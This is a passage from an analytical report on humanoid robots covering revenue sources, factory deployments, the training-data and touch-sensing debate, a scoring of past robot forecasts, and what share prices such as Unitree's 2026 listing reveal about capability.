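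Unitree published a more detailed breakdown when it prepared to list its shares. In the first nine months of 2025, 73.6% of its humanoid revenue came from research and education, 17.4% from commercial and consumer buyers, and 2.64%, or 15.7 million yuan (a little over $2 million), from industrial uses such as manufacturing and inspection. These figures are more than a year old, but they come from a company filing, and Unitree had a strong incentive to make its industrial sales look as large as it honestly could.

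Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). So a company can profit from making humanoids before they are useful in factories, but this doesn't show whether a factory would profit from owning one.

Some of the demand may come indirectly from investors and governments. In the first half of 2026, education and research institutions accounted for 55.5% of publicly disclosed Chinese contracts for humanoids and other embodied AI, government and public platforms for 20.6%, and industrial and technology companies for 21.1%. Huxiu describes a dispute that began in September over how much of robot makers' revenue from data-collection centres, joint ventures and industrial funds reflects lasting demand. When a fund pays for a centre that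 buys robots to produce training data, the shipment totals include those robots even though no customer has found a job for them, so these shipments largely reflect investors' willingness to fund robotics.

Total sales are also small compared with the funding. Smart Analytics Global expects the industry's revenue to reach about $1.6 billion in 2026, so investors are putting in more than $7 for every dollar customers spend.

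### Robots at work

American companies have received much of the investors' attention but have shipped few robots. According to the research firm Omdia, Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 (Fortune, 2026).

Agility has the best-documented American deployments. In December 2025 it announced that its robot Digit would work in a Texas warehouse run by the online retailer Mercado Libre, in addition to the bearing plant and the Georgia warehouse (O'Brien, 2025, *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots*). The farm machinery maker AGCO has signed a contract to use Digit in a Kansas factory in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. New customers are fairly good evidence that Digit can move boxes. But Agility still keeps its working robots in enclosures away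 from people, which removes one of the main advantages of a human-shaped robot.

Long use also exposed a fault that no demonstration would have revealed. In some Digits, a circuit board in the legs had bent enough after thousands of steps that a cable disconnected whenever the robot crouched, making it fall over. When the robot stood up again, the cable reconnected and the fault disappeared.

BMW's account of one working robot remains the strongest customer evidence for Figure. Tesla has less evidence to offer. In 2022 Musk thought people could probably buy an Optimus within three to five years, and HumanoidMegaHub now gives 2027 as the shipping date.

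Some Chinese humanoids do ordinary work. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot's robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI visited a pharmaceutical warehouse where a Galbot humanoid took boxes from a shelf and dropped them into a chute. It needed about 40 seconds per box, though Galbot said newer robots were twice as fast. The company had to train the robot for about five minutes on each new product.

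This is narrow work in a prepared space, much like the jobs that suited earlier robots. Companies tend to choose tasks that vary too much for ordinary automation but not too much for present AI. The range of such tasks is growing but still small compared with "many kinds of manual work by one machine". Shi Xiaoxin, who led robot products at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, asked before resigning where the company would put 10,000 robots if it built them.

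### Whether money can buy the missing data

New machines often go to laboratories first, so early sales to researchers don't rule out later use in factories. Researchers in the United States buy Unitree's robots because they are cheap enough to test software on, and better software may later make the same robots useful in factories. But laboratories could buy the robots for this purpose even if factories never did, so these sales don't show that factories will. Rethink also sold many of its robots to universities, and it closed. A steady rise in the industrial share of shipments would be better evidence. Counterpoint found such a rise in the first half of 2026, but public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter.

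Their stronger argument is that robots lack training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded billions of hours of hands at work. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, calls the shortage a "100,000-year data gap", after the time one person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. Recording is slow, because a person steering a robot for eight hours produces only eight hours of data.

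Companies can pay to record more data, and they now build "robot gyms" and give people goggles and gloves that capture their movements. GTAI (2026), the German government's trade agency, reports that the German company Neura planned to spend part of its funding on a robotics dataset. State of AI accepts that funding ahead of the evidence is sometimes the only way to build hardware that needs factories and years of data collection. If that is right, investment in humanoids helps produce capability instead of responding to it.

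A rough calculation suggests that investors could afford to record this much data. If Goldberg's figure assumes reading day and night, 100,000 years is about 876 million hours. At a hypothetical $10 an hour, recording that many hours would cost just under $9 billion, less than investors put into humanoids in the first eleven months of 2026. The comparison is loose, since an hour of folding towels may teach a model much less than an hour of varied reading. Holson estimates that each step towards handling new objects and places takes about ten times as much data, so even very large sums could run out after a few steps.

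The results from Bagherieh and colleagues suggest a cheaper solution. If general AI models can already control a robot without practice, robots may need far less data of their own than most companies have assumed. Robotics would benefit, although investors who paid for the recordings would be worse off.

### Cameras and touch

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are recording the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had both announced that they would train their humanoids on video of people doing tasks. Video records where the hands go, but not how hard they press or what the fingers feel.

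Brooks's case starts with the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a laboratory film from Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still see and can feel the rest of her hand.

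Brooks argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked so well for speech, images and text because engineers had already found ways to record the signal, store it and keep the parts that matter to people. Telephone companies, for example, had spent decades learning which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, so he thinks developers cannot feed it to a learning system. He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing by going directly from what they sense to what they do next, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

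Brooks concluded in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He has an interest in this forecast because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why they are worth making if humanoids will soon do the work.

Holson's tasks were a good test of the argument, and the result went partly against Brooks. Holson had expected spreading peanut butter and using a key to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots had none, but a wrist camera showed the knife bending and the bread squashing, which was apparently enough to judge the pressure. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras alone, and cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

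It now seems clear that robots can do some delicate tasks without touch. But Physical Intelligence's robots failed nearly half the time and were four to ten times slower than a person, while the woman with numb fingers was four times slower than usual. Robots are also slow for other reasons, including safety, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The resemblance does suggest a weaker version of Brooks's claim, that a robot needs touch to be fast and reliable enough for paid work, and the tests so far do not contradict it. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in October 2026 that large AI models could plan and navigate but had not solved what happens after a robot makes contact with something.

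A camera-only robot that kept up with a human worker on varied, fiddly tasks for a full shift would refute even the weaker claim. If no such robot appears, companies may have to re-record much of their data with touch sensors, which Holson describes as more expensive, more delicate and far less advanced than cameras.

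## Dated forecasts by analysts, companies and experts since 2000

It will take years to find out whether Holson or Brooks is more accurate about how soon robots will be useful. But the dates set in many older forecasts, from several kinds of forecaster, have already passed.

### Rules for scoring

A forecast is worth scoring only if it has a date and could turn out wrong. In January 2016 Demaitre predicted that industrial automation would keep raising productivity, that robots would become more autonomous and that people would find new applications for AI. Reviewing the list that December, Demaitre called the first "a pretty safe prediction". All three were safe, so their success is little evidence of skill, because a poor forecaster would have been about as likely as a good one to get them right.

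Forecasts of capability, sales and funding also need separate scores.

A forecast should also be judged by what its words meant when it was written. Brooks points out that "self-driving car" once meant a car that needed no driver, on board or remote, and now usually means a taxi service. He expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change similarly, to include machines with wheels, three arms or suction cups. A forecast of humanoids in every factory would be much easier to fulfil under the later meaning.

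Finally, a score means little without a comparison, such as how well one would have done by assuming that nothing changed.

### Industrial robots

The UN Economic Commission for Europe and the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, used to publish a yearly survey of the world's robots. *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003), a summary of the 2002 edition, reports 757,000 industrial robots in use at the end of 2001 and forecasts 965,000 for the end of 2005. American Machinist later gave the federation's estimate for that date as 923,000 to 1,120,000.

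The forecast fell inside the range, but this was an easy test because the range is 197,000 robots wide and the forecasters expected the stock to grow by only 208,000. The uncertainty comes from how long robots last. The statisticians derived the 2001 figure from past sales by assuming a service life of 12 years, and 15 years would have given 1,020,000. Since the forecast started from the 12-year figure, it should probably be compared with the lower estimate for 2005. On that basis it was about 5% too high and overestimated growth by a quarter. It was still more useful than assuming no change, which would have been 18% too low.

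The same survey forecast sales of just over 104,000 robots in 2005. Factories installed 126,700, so the forecast was 18% too low. The gap was proportionally larger in Japan, where factories installed 50,500 against a forecast of about 36,000. The survey's stock forecast was nevertheless too high, so either sales were weak in the years before 2005 or factories scrapped their robots sooner than expected.

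These errors are tiny compared with those in the forecasts for 1990, which put the American robot stock at 1.4 to 4.1 times its actual size. But the question was also much easier, because the forecasters were looking four years ahead at an established machine and nearly four-fifths of the robots in their forecast already existed.

### Home and service robots

The same two organisations' forecasts were less accurate when the machines were new. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000) reports their projection that buyers would install almost 24,000 service robots from 1999 to 2002, and possibly close to half a million robot vacuum cleaners as well. A year later, according to *World survey reports boom in robot investment* (2001), they thought vacuum sales could pass a quarter of a million by 2003 if the price was right. The 2002 survey described robot vacuums as having only just reached the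 market.

The first vacuum forecast was therefore almost certainly far too high. The second may have come close, since the Roomba went on sale in 2002 and sold well, but it included the condition "if the price was right", so almost any result would have been consistent with it.

The service robot forecast also looks too high. It projected 24,000 installations over four years. The world had about 5,000 service robots at the end of 1998 and, three years into the forecast, about 12,000 for professional use. The later count excludes home robots, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but installations were probably well behind the forecast.

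The 1999 survey also forecast that between 2009 and 2014 household robots could be spreading as personal computers and mobile phones had. It described a robot that would empty the dishwasher, lay the table and take out the rubbish. The reasons given were that robots would get cheaper, like other electronics, and that people would be used to homes full of connected devices. Homes did fill up with connected devices, and robot vacuums spread, but robots still could not handle the dishes.

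### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He marked most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He reviewed the whole list again in mid-2026.

| Capability | Prediction made in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
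| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030, affordable one no earlier than 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| Carrying a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Giving elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
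| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Still open |
| A conversational agent with long-term memory that does not become repetitive | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |

None of the "no earlier than" predictions about physical robots has failed. But such a prediction can fail only if the capability arrives before the stated date, so it remains correct even if the capability never arrives. Someone who wrote "not within ten years" beside ten much-discussed capabilities, two of which then arrived within the decade, would be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about any of them.

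Brooks predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a large area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. No city has seriously considered such a ban, so he counts 2027 as correct for the earliest date and describes the 2031 deadline as "in grave danger".

Brooks's one-sided predictions still deserve some credit because they contradicted what many people believed. In 2018 executives were promising driverless cars within about three years, and he recalls that many readers thought he was very pessimistic. His record is good evidence that the executives were too optimistic, but much weaker evidence that he knows when useful robots will arrive.

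He also grades his own predictions, and in 2026 he marked two about robotics as correct 18 months before their date. That was probably safe, but a strict judge would have waited. He dismisses as theatre a 2019 film from a carmaker and a robot company in which a humanoid leaves a van and delivers a parcel to a doorstep. This is reasonable, since the prediction was about getting the parcel inside the house, but someone with no stake in the answer should make such decisions.

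His treatment of driverless taxis is less consistent. He had predicted that fifty large American cities would not have them before 2028, and he agreed to count services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can help the cars, though this did not change the result. He had also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi that let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. If he had counted the same services here, that prediction would probably have failed already, but he left it open.

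He was arguably too hard on himself in grading his prediction about the conversational agent. Some chatbots could already store notes from earlier conversations by 2025, so a more lenient judge might have passed it.

Brooks's robotics companies (iRobot, Rethink and now Robust AI) give him an interest in the outcome, but also unusual experience. He has published a slide from 1998 in which he made nearly the same case for humanoids that companies make today. Having made such promises himself, he may be a good judge of them, or he may be too ready to assume that others will fail in the same way.

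Although he is a well-known sceptic, he thinks his predictions were a little too optimistic overall. He writes that his 2030 and 2035 dates for household robots are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one. These were "no earlier than" predictions, which slow progress cannot make wrong, so he apparently also thought of those years as rough arrival dates.

Brooks's latest prediction about humanoids, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, is that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This will be hard to score because he has since added that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. A better version would specify some tasks and how fast and reliably a robot must do them.

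### AI researchers and robot bodies

Surveys of researchers avoid some of these problems, because respondents give probabilities and other people score them. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Each researcher answered a random selection of the questions (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016).

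Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later. By his judgement ten of the 32 tasks had happened, and the researchers had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities:

> Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The researchers scored 0.21, while someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). Shuffling their answers among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests that they knew something about which tasks would come first. But Levermore judged that robotics had moved more slowly than they expected, and that writing and coding had moved faster.

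Three of the tasks need a robot body. The hardest-sounding one, whose wording comes from Inverse, was to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* converts the median answers into calendar dates, and the other dates below follow from Levermore's figures.

| Task | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Late 2026 |
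| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2018 | 2021–2022 | 2026 | Not shown |
| Win the 5-kilometre race | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Robots are fast enough |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Not shown |

The race forecast was very accurate. On April 19, 2026, a humanoid robot named Flash ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, navigating autonomously (China Today, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026). The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds. At Flash's average pace, 5 kilometres takes just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run that distance.

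A year earlier, the forecast would have looked hopeless. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that 21 humanoids started the 2025 race and six finished. All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide them. Nearly all of the visible progress came in the last of the ten years.

The researchers gave laundry a 90% chance of being feasible by 2026, but Physical Intelligence's robots still needed some help with it that year and had been much slower than people at most household tasks. Laundry might still meet the definition of "feasible", since a leading laboratory might manage it within a year if it worked on little else. The Lego task looks further off, because a general robot model rarely completed even one precise Lego task, though it had not been designed specifically for Lego.

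The researchers had the order wrong when they expected robots to match people at folding clothes four or five years before outrunning a champion. They may have judged the tasks by how hard people find them, but running was easier than folding clothes for engineers to simulate and score.

With so few tasks, the score depends heavily on the scoring date. By Levermore's method, the three robot forecasts had an excellent Brier score of 0.09 in early 2023, when none of the tasks had been achieved and the researchers had expected only laundry to be close. At the ten-year mark in 2026, the score is 0.44, mostly because of laundry, which is much worse than a forecast of 50% for every task would have scored.

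The laundry forecast also changed quickly, moving by more than seven years in three years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median researcher expected to wait ten more years, until 2029. But only 19 people answered the question, and at least five of them said exactly ten years. Seventeen people answered the Lego question, giving a median of nine years and a range from two to 100.

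Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median of ten years, but those who were asked for the probability of it happening within ten years gave a median of only 27.5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a later round in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers, which should make future scoring less dependent on a handful of people.

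### Companies' own dates

Elon Musk's 2022 estimate for Tesla's Optimus implied that people could probably buy one between 2025 and 2027. Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started production in Fremont, California. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk now expects the first customer deliveries in late 2027, because of problems with the hands, durability and AI. According to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, these would go to other companies. Even if Tesla meets the new date, deliveries will start at the end of the period Musk originally estimated, and households will not be among the first customers.

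Musk also expects to need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, nearly as many as Counterpoint counted worldwide in the whole first half of 2026. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus, and that Musk warned investors not to expect large sales in 2027. The factory's planned capacity is a million robots a year, and Tesla hopes eventually to make ten million a year in Texas. These figures reflect how many robots Tesla hopes to sell and are almost no evidence of what the robots can do.

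Musk made one short-term forecast about capability. In October he said that within a month or two Tesla would release a video of Optimus doing things nobody had programmed in advance. The video would be weak evidence even if it arrived on time, because Tesla would need only one good take.

Huxiu has collected several estimates by Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, of when robotics will have its "ChatGPT moment", a sudden jump in general ability like the one chatbots made in 2022.

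| Date of statement | Estimate | Implied years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | One to three years, if things go well | 2026–2028 |
| August 20, 2026 | Two or three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | 2028–2036 |
| October 12, 2026 | Perhaps within one or two years | By 2027 or 2028 |
| October 22, 2026 | One to three years | 2027–2029 |

The latest possible date moved from 2028 to 2036 and most of the way back within 14 months. Wang gave the most cautious estimate the day after Unitree's shares began trading, when a founder has good reason to be careful, but Huxiu links the changes to progress in large AI models. The expected wait was as long in the last estimate as in the first. None of the estimates can be scored strictly, because people could argue indefinitely about whether such a moment had occurred.

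Wang was sometimes too optimistic, but he said in October that his biggest mistake of the past decade or more was not believing in AI enough.

### Error by type of forecaster

State of AI wrongly predicted that investment in humanoids would fade, in one of the few clear forecasts about funding. It found the same pattern elsewhere in its record, where a reasonable view of the product led to a wrong forecast about the money. Brookings had earlier expected too much investment in driverless cars. These two forecasts are not enough to establish a bias in either direction.

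| Forecaster and year | Subject | Claim | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN and robotics federation, 2002 | Stock | 965,000 industrial robots in use | 2005 | About 5% too high |
| UN and robotics federation, 2002 | Sales | 104,000 industrial robots | 2005 | 18% too low |
| UN and robotics federation, 1999 | Sales | Possibly half a million robot vacuums | 1999–2002 | Almost certainly far too high |
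| AI researchers, 2016 | Capability | Laundry (even chance) | 2021–2022 | More than four years too early |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Capability | 5-kilometre race (even chance) | 2026 | Right to within about a year |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Capability | Lego (even chance) | 2026 | Too early, by an unknown amount |
| Brooks, 2018 | Capability | No demonstration of parcel delivery into a house | Before 2025 | Correct, by his own grading |
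| Musk, 2022 | Sales | The public can buy Optimus | 2025–2027 | Not yet |
| State of AI, 2024 | Funding | Humanoid investment fades | 2025 | Wrong direction |

Forecasters did best with machines that factories had been buying for decades. When they were wrong about new capabilities, they mostly expected robots too soon, and the promises about driverless cars followed the same pattern. Company heads have the worst record and the strongest reasons to name an early date. The main exception is the race, which doesn't require hands.

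The samples are too small to rank the groups with any confidence. Two of the three robot tasks in the 2016 survey missed their even-chance date, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see at least two of three miss half the time. Laundry also missed its 90% date, which is more surprising, but such a forecaster should still expect about three misses of that kind in a list of 32 tasks. The rows are also not independent, because the same organisations or people made several of the forecasts.

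Brooks and State of AI published reviews of their own predictions, which makes their forecasts easy to check. Most people who were badly wrong about robots have not, so the average forecaster was probably less accurate than the table suggests.

### Projections for 2035 and 2050

The most quoted forecasts about humanoids are for dates still years away. Goldman Sachs projects a market of $38 billion in 2035, up from the $6 billion it earlier projected for the same year. At least one of these projections will be wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more. If humanoid revenue is about $1.6 billion in 2026, as Smart Analytics Global expects, it would have to grow by about 42% a year to reach $38 billion in 2035 and 16% a year to reach $6 billion.

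Morgan Stanley projects more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, build a scenario from this figure and an estimate of about 10,000 humanoids in 2025. That requires growth of about 58% a year for 25 years. Total launches of the Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks regards as exceptionally fast for a complex machine. Zaccone and colleagues point out that a billion complicated machines is not absurd, since the world already has about 1.7 billion motor vehicles. But it took more than a century to build up that many vehicles.

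Humanoid shipments are currently ahead of the 58% path, which requires a total of only about 16,000 by the end of 2026. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. This lead is not very reassuring, because most of the robots went to entertainment, research and similar uses. American factory robots also kept pace with most forecasts for 1990 at first, before growth slowed sharply.

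Morgan Stanley forecasts 40,000 humanoids in the United States in 2030, 1.4 million in 2036, 8.4 million in 2040 and 62.7 million in 2050, according to figures reproduced by Zaccone and colleagues. Brooks mentions the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, more than 300 times Morgan Stanley's figure for the same year, so a count in 2030 should make clear which forecast was closer. The count will do little to test Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2050, because 40,000 robots are less than a tenth of 1% of the number it expects by then.

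## Share prices, stock listings and prediction markets as forecasts

A robot maker's share price is a forecast of the company's profits, which may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what its robots can do. This limits what the price can show about capability, even though one might expect share prices to forecast better than analysts do. Traders lose money when they are wrong and can change their minds every day, while an analyst who is wrong about 2050 loses very little.

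### What a share price forecasts

In the standard theory, a company is worth all the profits its owners can expect, with later profits counting for less:

> value = sum over all future years t of (expected profit in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly return that investors require. The formula leaves out what customers save by using the robots and what rival makers earn.

Suppose investors expect a company to sell 50,000 robots a year indefinitely. Each sells for $60,000 and costs $40,000 to make, so the yearly profit is $1 billion. If investors require a 10% annual return, the company is worth $10 billion. Then a rival copies the robot and the price falls to $44,000. At that price the company sells 100,000 robots a year, but it makes only $4,000 on each, so it is worth $4 billion. Its shares have lost 60% of their value, even though its robots work as well as before, it sells twice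 as many, and customers pay $16,000 less for each one.

Now suppose that no rival appears, but the robots need ten more years of development. Even ignoring the cost of that work, the company's value falls 61%, to about $3.9 billion. Someone who saw only the share price could not tell this case from the first, in which the robots work.

Interest rates also make share prices harder to read as forecasts. If investors require a 12% annual return instead of 10%, a company whose robots are ready loses 17% of its value, and one whose robots are ten years away loses about 30%.

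iRobot is a real example of the first case, since cheaper rivals helped to make its old shares worthless although its robots still worked.

A fund that holds many robotics companies partly avoids this problem, since it may also own the winning rival, but customers can still take most of the gains. The first broad robotics fund, ROBO, began trading in New York in October 2013. By the end of 2024 its price had slightly more than doubled, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had more than tripled. The number of industrial robots in use worldwide also more than tripled over roughly the same years, according to the International Federation of Robotics. An investor who had foreseen the spread of robots would still have done better by buying the S&P 500. Part of the difference is unrelated to robots, because ROBO holds many foreign shares, which generally lagged behind American ones.

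### Robot makers that merged with SPACs

Companies going public through an ordinary American listing rarely publish revenue forecasts, because shareholders may sue if the forecasts prove wrong. From 2020 to 2022, companies that merged with SPACs published revenue forecasts freely, often for several years ahead, because many lawyers thought the law protected forecasts made in a merger. The US securities regulator removed that protection in 2024.

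SPAC shares normally start at $10, which makes the outcomes easy to compare.

| Company | Product | Value implied by the merger | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embark | Driverless truck software | About $5 billion (2021) | Sold for $71 million in 2023 |
| Berkshire Grey | Warehouse robots that pick and sort goods | About $2.7 billion (2021) | SoftBank bought out the other shareholders at $1.40 a share in 2023 |
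| Sarcos | Robots that a worker wears or steers | About $1.3 billion (2021) | Stopped making robots in 2023 and turned to software |
| Aurora | Driverless truck software | About $13 billion (2021) | Just over $1 a share at the end of 2022, about $6 at the end of 2024 |

Aurora had planned to launch driverless trucks by the end of 2023, but began paid driverless deliveries in Texas in May 2025. Anyone who judged the technology by Aurora's share price at the end of 2022 would have been much too pessimistic. The price then rose about fivefold in the two years before the trucks were ready, which is some evidence that traders expected the launch. But Aurora was reporting its progress publicly throughout, and many other risky technology shares were also recovering. Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although it said the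 software was still doing the driving.

Agility's planned merger, at roughly $2.5 billion, will provide another test. Beer reports that the company expects the cost of running its robot Digit to fall from $10–12 an hour to $2–3 as production grows. This forecast has no date, so it can't be proved wrong. Agility also says that a customer who would otherwise pay a worker $30 an hour recovers the cost in under two years. At a subscription of $8,500 a month, a robot that worked two eight-hour shifts every day of a 30-day month would save that customer about $5,900 a month. Two years of savings would cover an installation costing about $140,000.

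The saving is based on Digit working as fast as a person. At half that speed, it would do the equivalent of 240 hours of human work, worth $7,200, and the customer would lose $1,300 a month. Beer therefore recommends judging robots by the cost of each completed unit of work. That cost would be a much better guide to Digit's capability than Agility's share price.

### Unitree's first three months

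Unitree is a more detailed example because its share price moved so far so quickly. The company offered about 40.45 million shares, a tenth of the total, at 150.80 yuan each, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), which the Shanghai exchange republished. That price valued Unitree at about 61 billion yuan, or $9 billion. Trading began on August 19.

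| Date in 2026 | Price per share (yuan) | Value of the company (billion yuan) | Price divided by issue price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue price | 150.80 | 61 | 1.0 |
| August 19, opening | 1,100 | 445 | 7.3 |
| August 19, close | 845 | 342 | 5.6 |
| August 26, close | 591.53 | 239 | 3.9 |
| October 15, low | 404.03 | 163 | 2.7 |
| October 19 | About 496 | 201 | 3.3 |
| November 10, close | 761.01 | 308 | 5.0 |

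Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), which the exchange republished, confirms the opening price. Gordon (2026), in *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%*, values Unitree at about $66 billion after the first day, but that figure matches the opening price. At the close, Unitree was worth about $50 billion, still more than Figure's $39 billion.

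The first-day jump is very weak evidence about robots. Gordon explains that mainland regulators try to keep issue prices low to protect small investors, so large gains are common. Shares in the memory-chip maker ChangXin also rose 460% on their first day of trading in July. The Standard's *Chinese regulators bar low quality firms from IPO market, FT reports* cites a median first-day return of 1.73 times on mainland listings, based on figures from the bank HSBC.

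Only 7.4% of Unitree's shares could be traded at first, according to Caixin Global's *Unitree Shares Slide as Investors Reassess Humanoid Robot Valuations* (2026), and analysts blamed this for much of the speculation. Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026) reports that trading on the first day equalled 85% of the available shares. About 23 billion yuan of trades therefore valued the company at 342 billion yuan. As in Figure's funding round, a small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the value of the whole business, and early investors who knew it much better could not yet sell.

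The World Humanoid Robot Games opened three days after Unitree's listing. A robot named Tien Kung Ultra won the 400 metres there in 38.15 seconds, faster than any person has run it. Unitree's shares fell that week, and by August 27 they were 44% below their peak.

The fall may still have been a sensible response to the games, because rivals' robots won. Unitree won two silver medals and no golds, although it said it had cut back some entries to focus on mass production. Caixin Global also reports that price competition is growing, with one Unitree humanoid selling from 29,900 yuan, and that wealthy makers of electric cars and consumer electronics are entering the business. All this could reduce Unitree's profits even as humanoids improved, as in the example of the copied robot.

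Politics also affects the price. In late July, the United States banned new foreign-made robots. Unitree had earned 18% of its 2025 revenue there, Gordon reports, so the ban could lower its profits without changing what its robots can do.

### Whether the rebound foresaw anything

From October 15 to November 10, Unitree's shares rose 88%, adding about 144 billion yuan to the company's value. Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026) attributes the rise partly to a general rally in robotics shares and partly to outside interest in Unitree's robots. On November 4, Apple researchers published a control system for humanoids and tested it on Unitree's G1. The robot succeeded an average of 91% of the time in 360 tests across six places it had not seen or mapped.

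That is evidence of capability, and the share price had risen 65% from its low before the paper appeared. But the price had been higher still in August. The October rise is weak evidence that traders foresaw the result, because they had sold the shares heavily a few weeks earlier. The successful software also came from Apple, and the researchers released the code, so anyone who buys a G1 can use it. The result suggests that laboratories will want the robot, but less clearly that Unitree will earn much from the software.

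Unitree's profits do not explain the rebound. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose 70%, but profit fell to 112.7 million yuan because the company was spending much more on AI. On October 26, before publishing those results, Unitree warned of abnormal movements in its share price. At the time, its shares cost 465 times the past year's earnings per share, compared with an average of 38.5 for makers of general equipment. At that average multiple, Unitree's November market value of 308 billion yuan would require a yearly profit of 8 billion yuan, about 29 times what it earned in 2025.

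The share price did not always move with founder Wang Xingxing's forecasts. The shares fell more than 18% on August 20, the day he gave his most cautious estimate, but they reached their lowest point three days after he gave a much more hopeful one on October 12.

Wang Huadong, an early backer of Unitree whose venture firm led a funding round for the company in 2021, recalled visiting a Silicon Valley robotics laboratory in March 2024. Eight Unitree robots there still worked, while most of the other makers' machines had broken, according to Huxiu. This is one person's recollection, and Wang had a stake in the company. Still, a customer's working robots are a better sign of reliability than a share price that halves and nearly doubles again within three months.

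Wang Huadong also said that a cluster of listings by leading robot makers would probably mark the peak of the boom. Private funding did fall sharply in the autumn, although Unitree's shares had recovered most of their first-day closing value by November 10.

### How the listing affected other companies

The fall in shares such as Unitree's was reportedly one reason Chinese regulators slowed humanoid listings in September, along with the private funding frenzy and the long queue of applicants. According to The Information, companies that wanted to list would have to show recurring revenue, and either shrinking losses or real innovation. Reuters said in *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree's volatile debut, The Information reports* that it could not verify the report. Later that month, Huandong, which makes precision gears for robot joints, withdrew its application to list in Shanghai.

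If the report is right, future listings will be a slightly better signal of capability than past ones, because the new rules should make it harder for a company with only demonstrations to qualify. The rules will also leave more robot makers without a public share price.

Share prices can expose doubtful private valuations. Mech-Mind, which makes vision systems for robots, listed in Hong Kong on September 1 at HK$101.70, fell below that price on its first day and later dropped to HK$78.05. Huxiu also reports that existing shares in a private robotics company were on offer at a valuation of 12 billion yuan, while few investors would buy new shares at 22 billion. If both figures refer to the same company, the valuation for new shares was nearly twice what some existing shareholders would accept.

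The effect on funding was uneven. XPeng's humanoid business signed agreements to raise $900 million around the time of Unitree's slump, and several startups also raised money.

### UBTech

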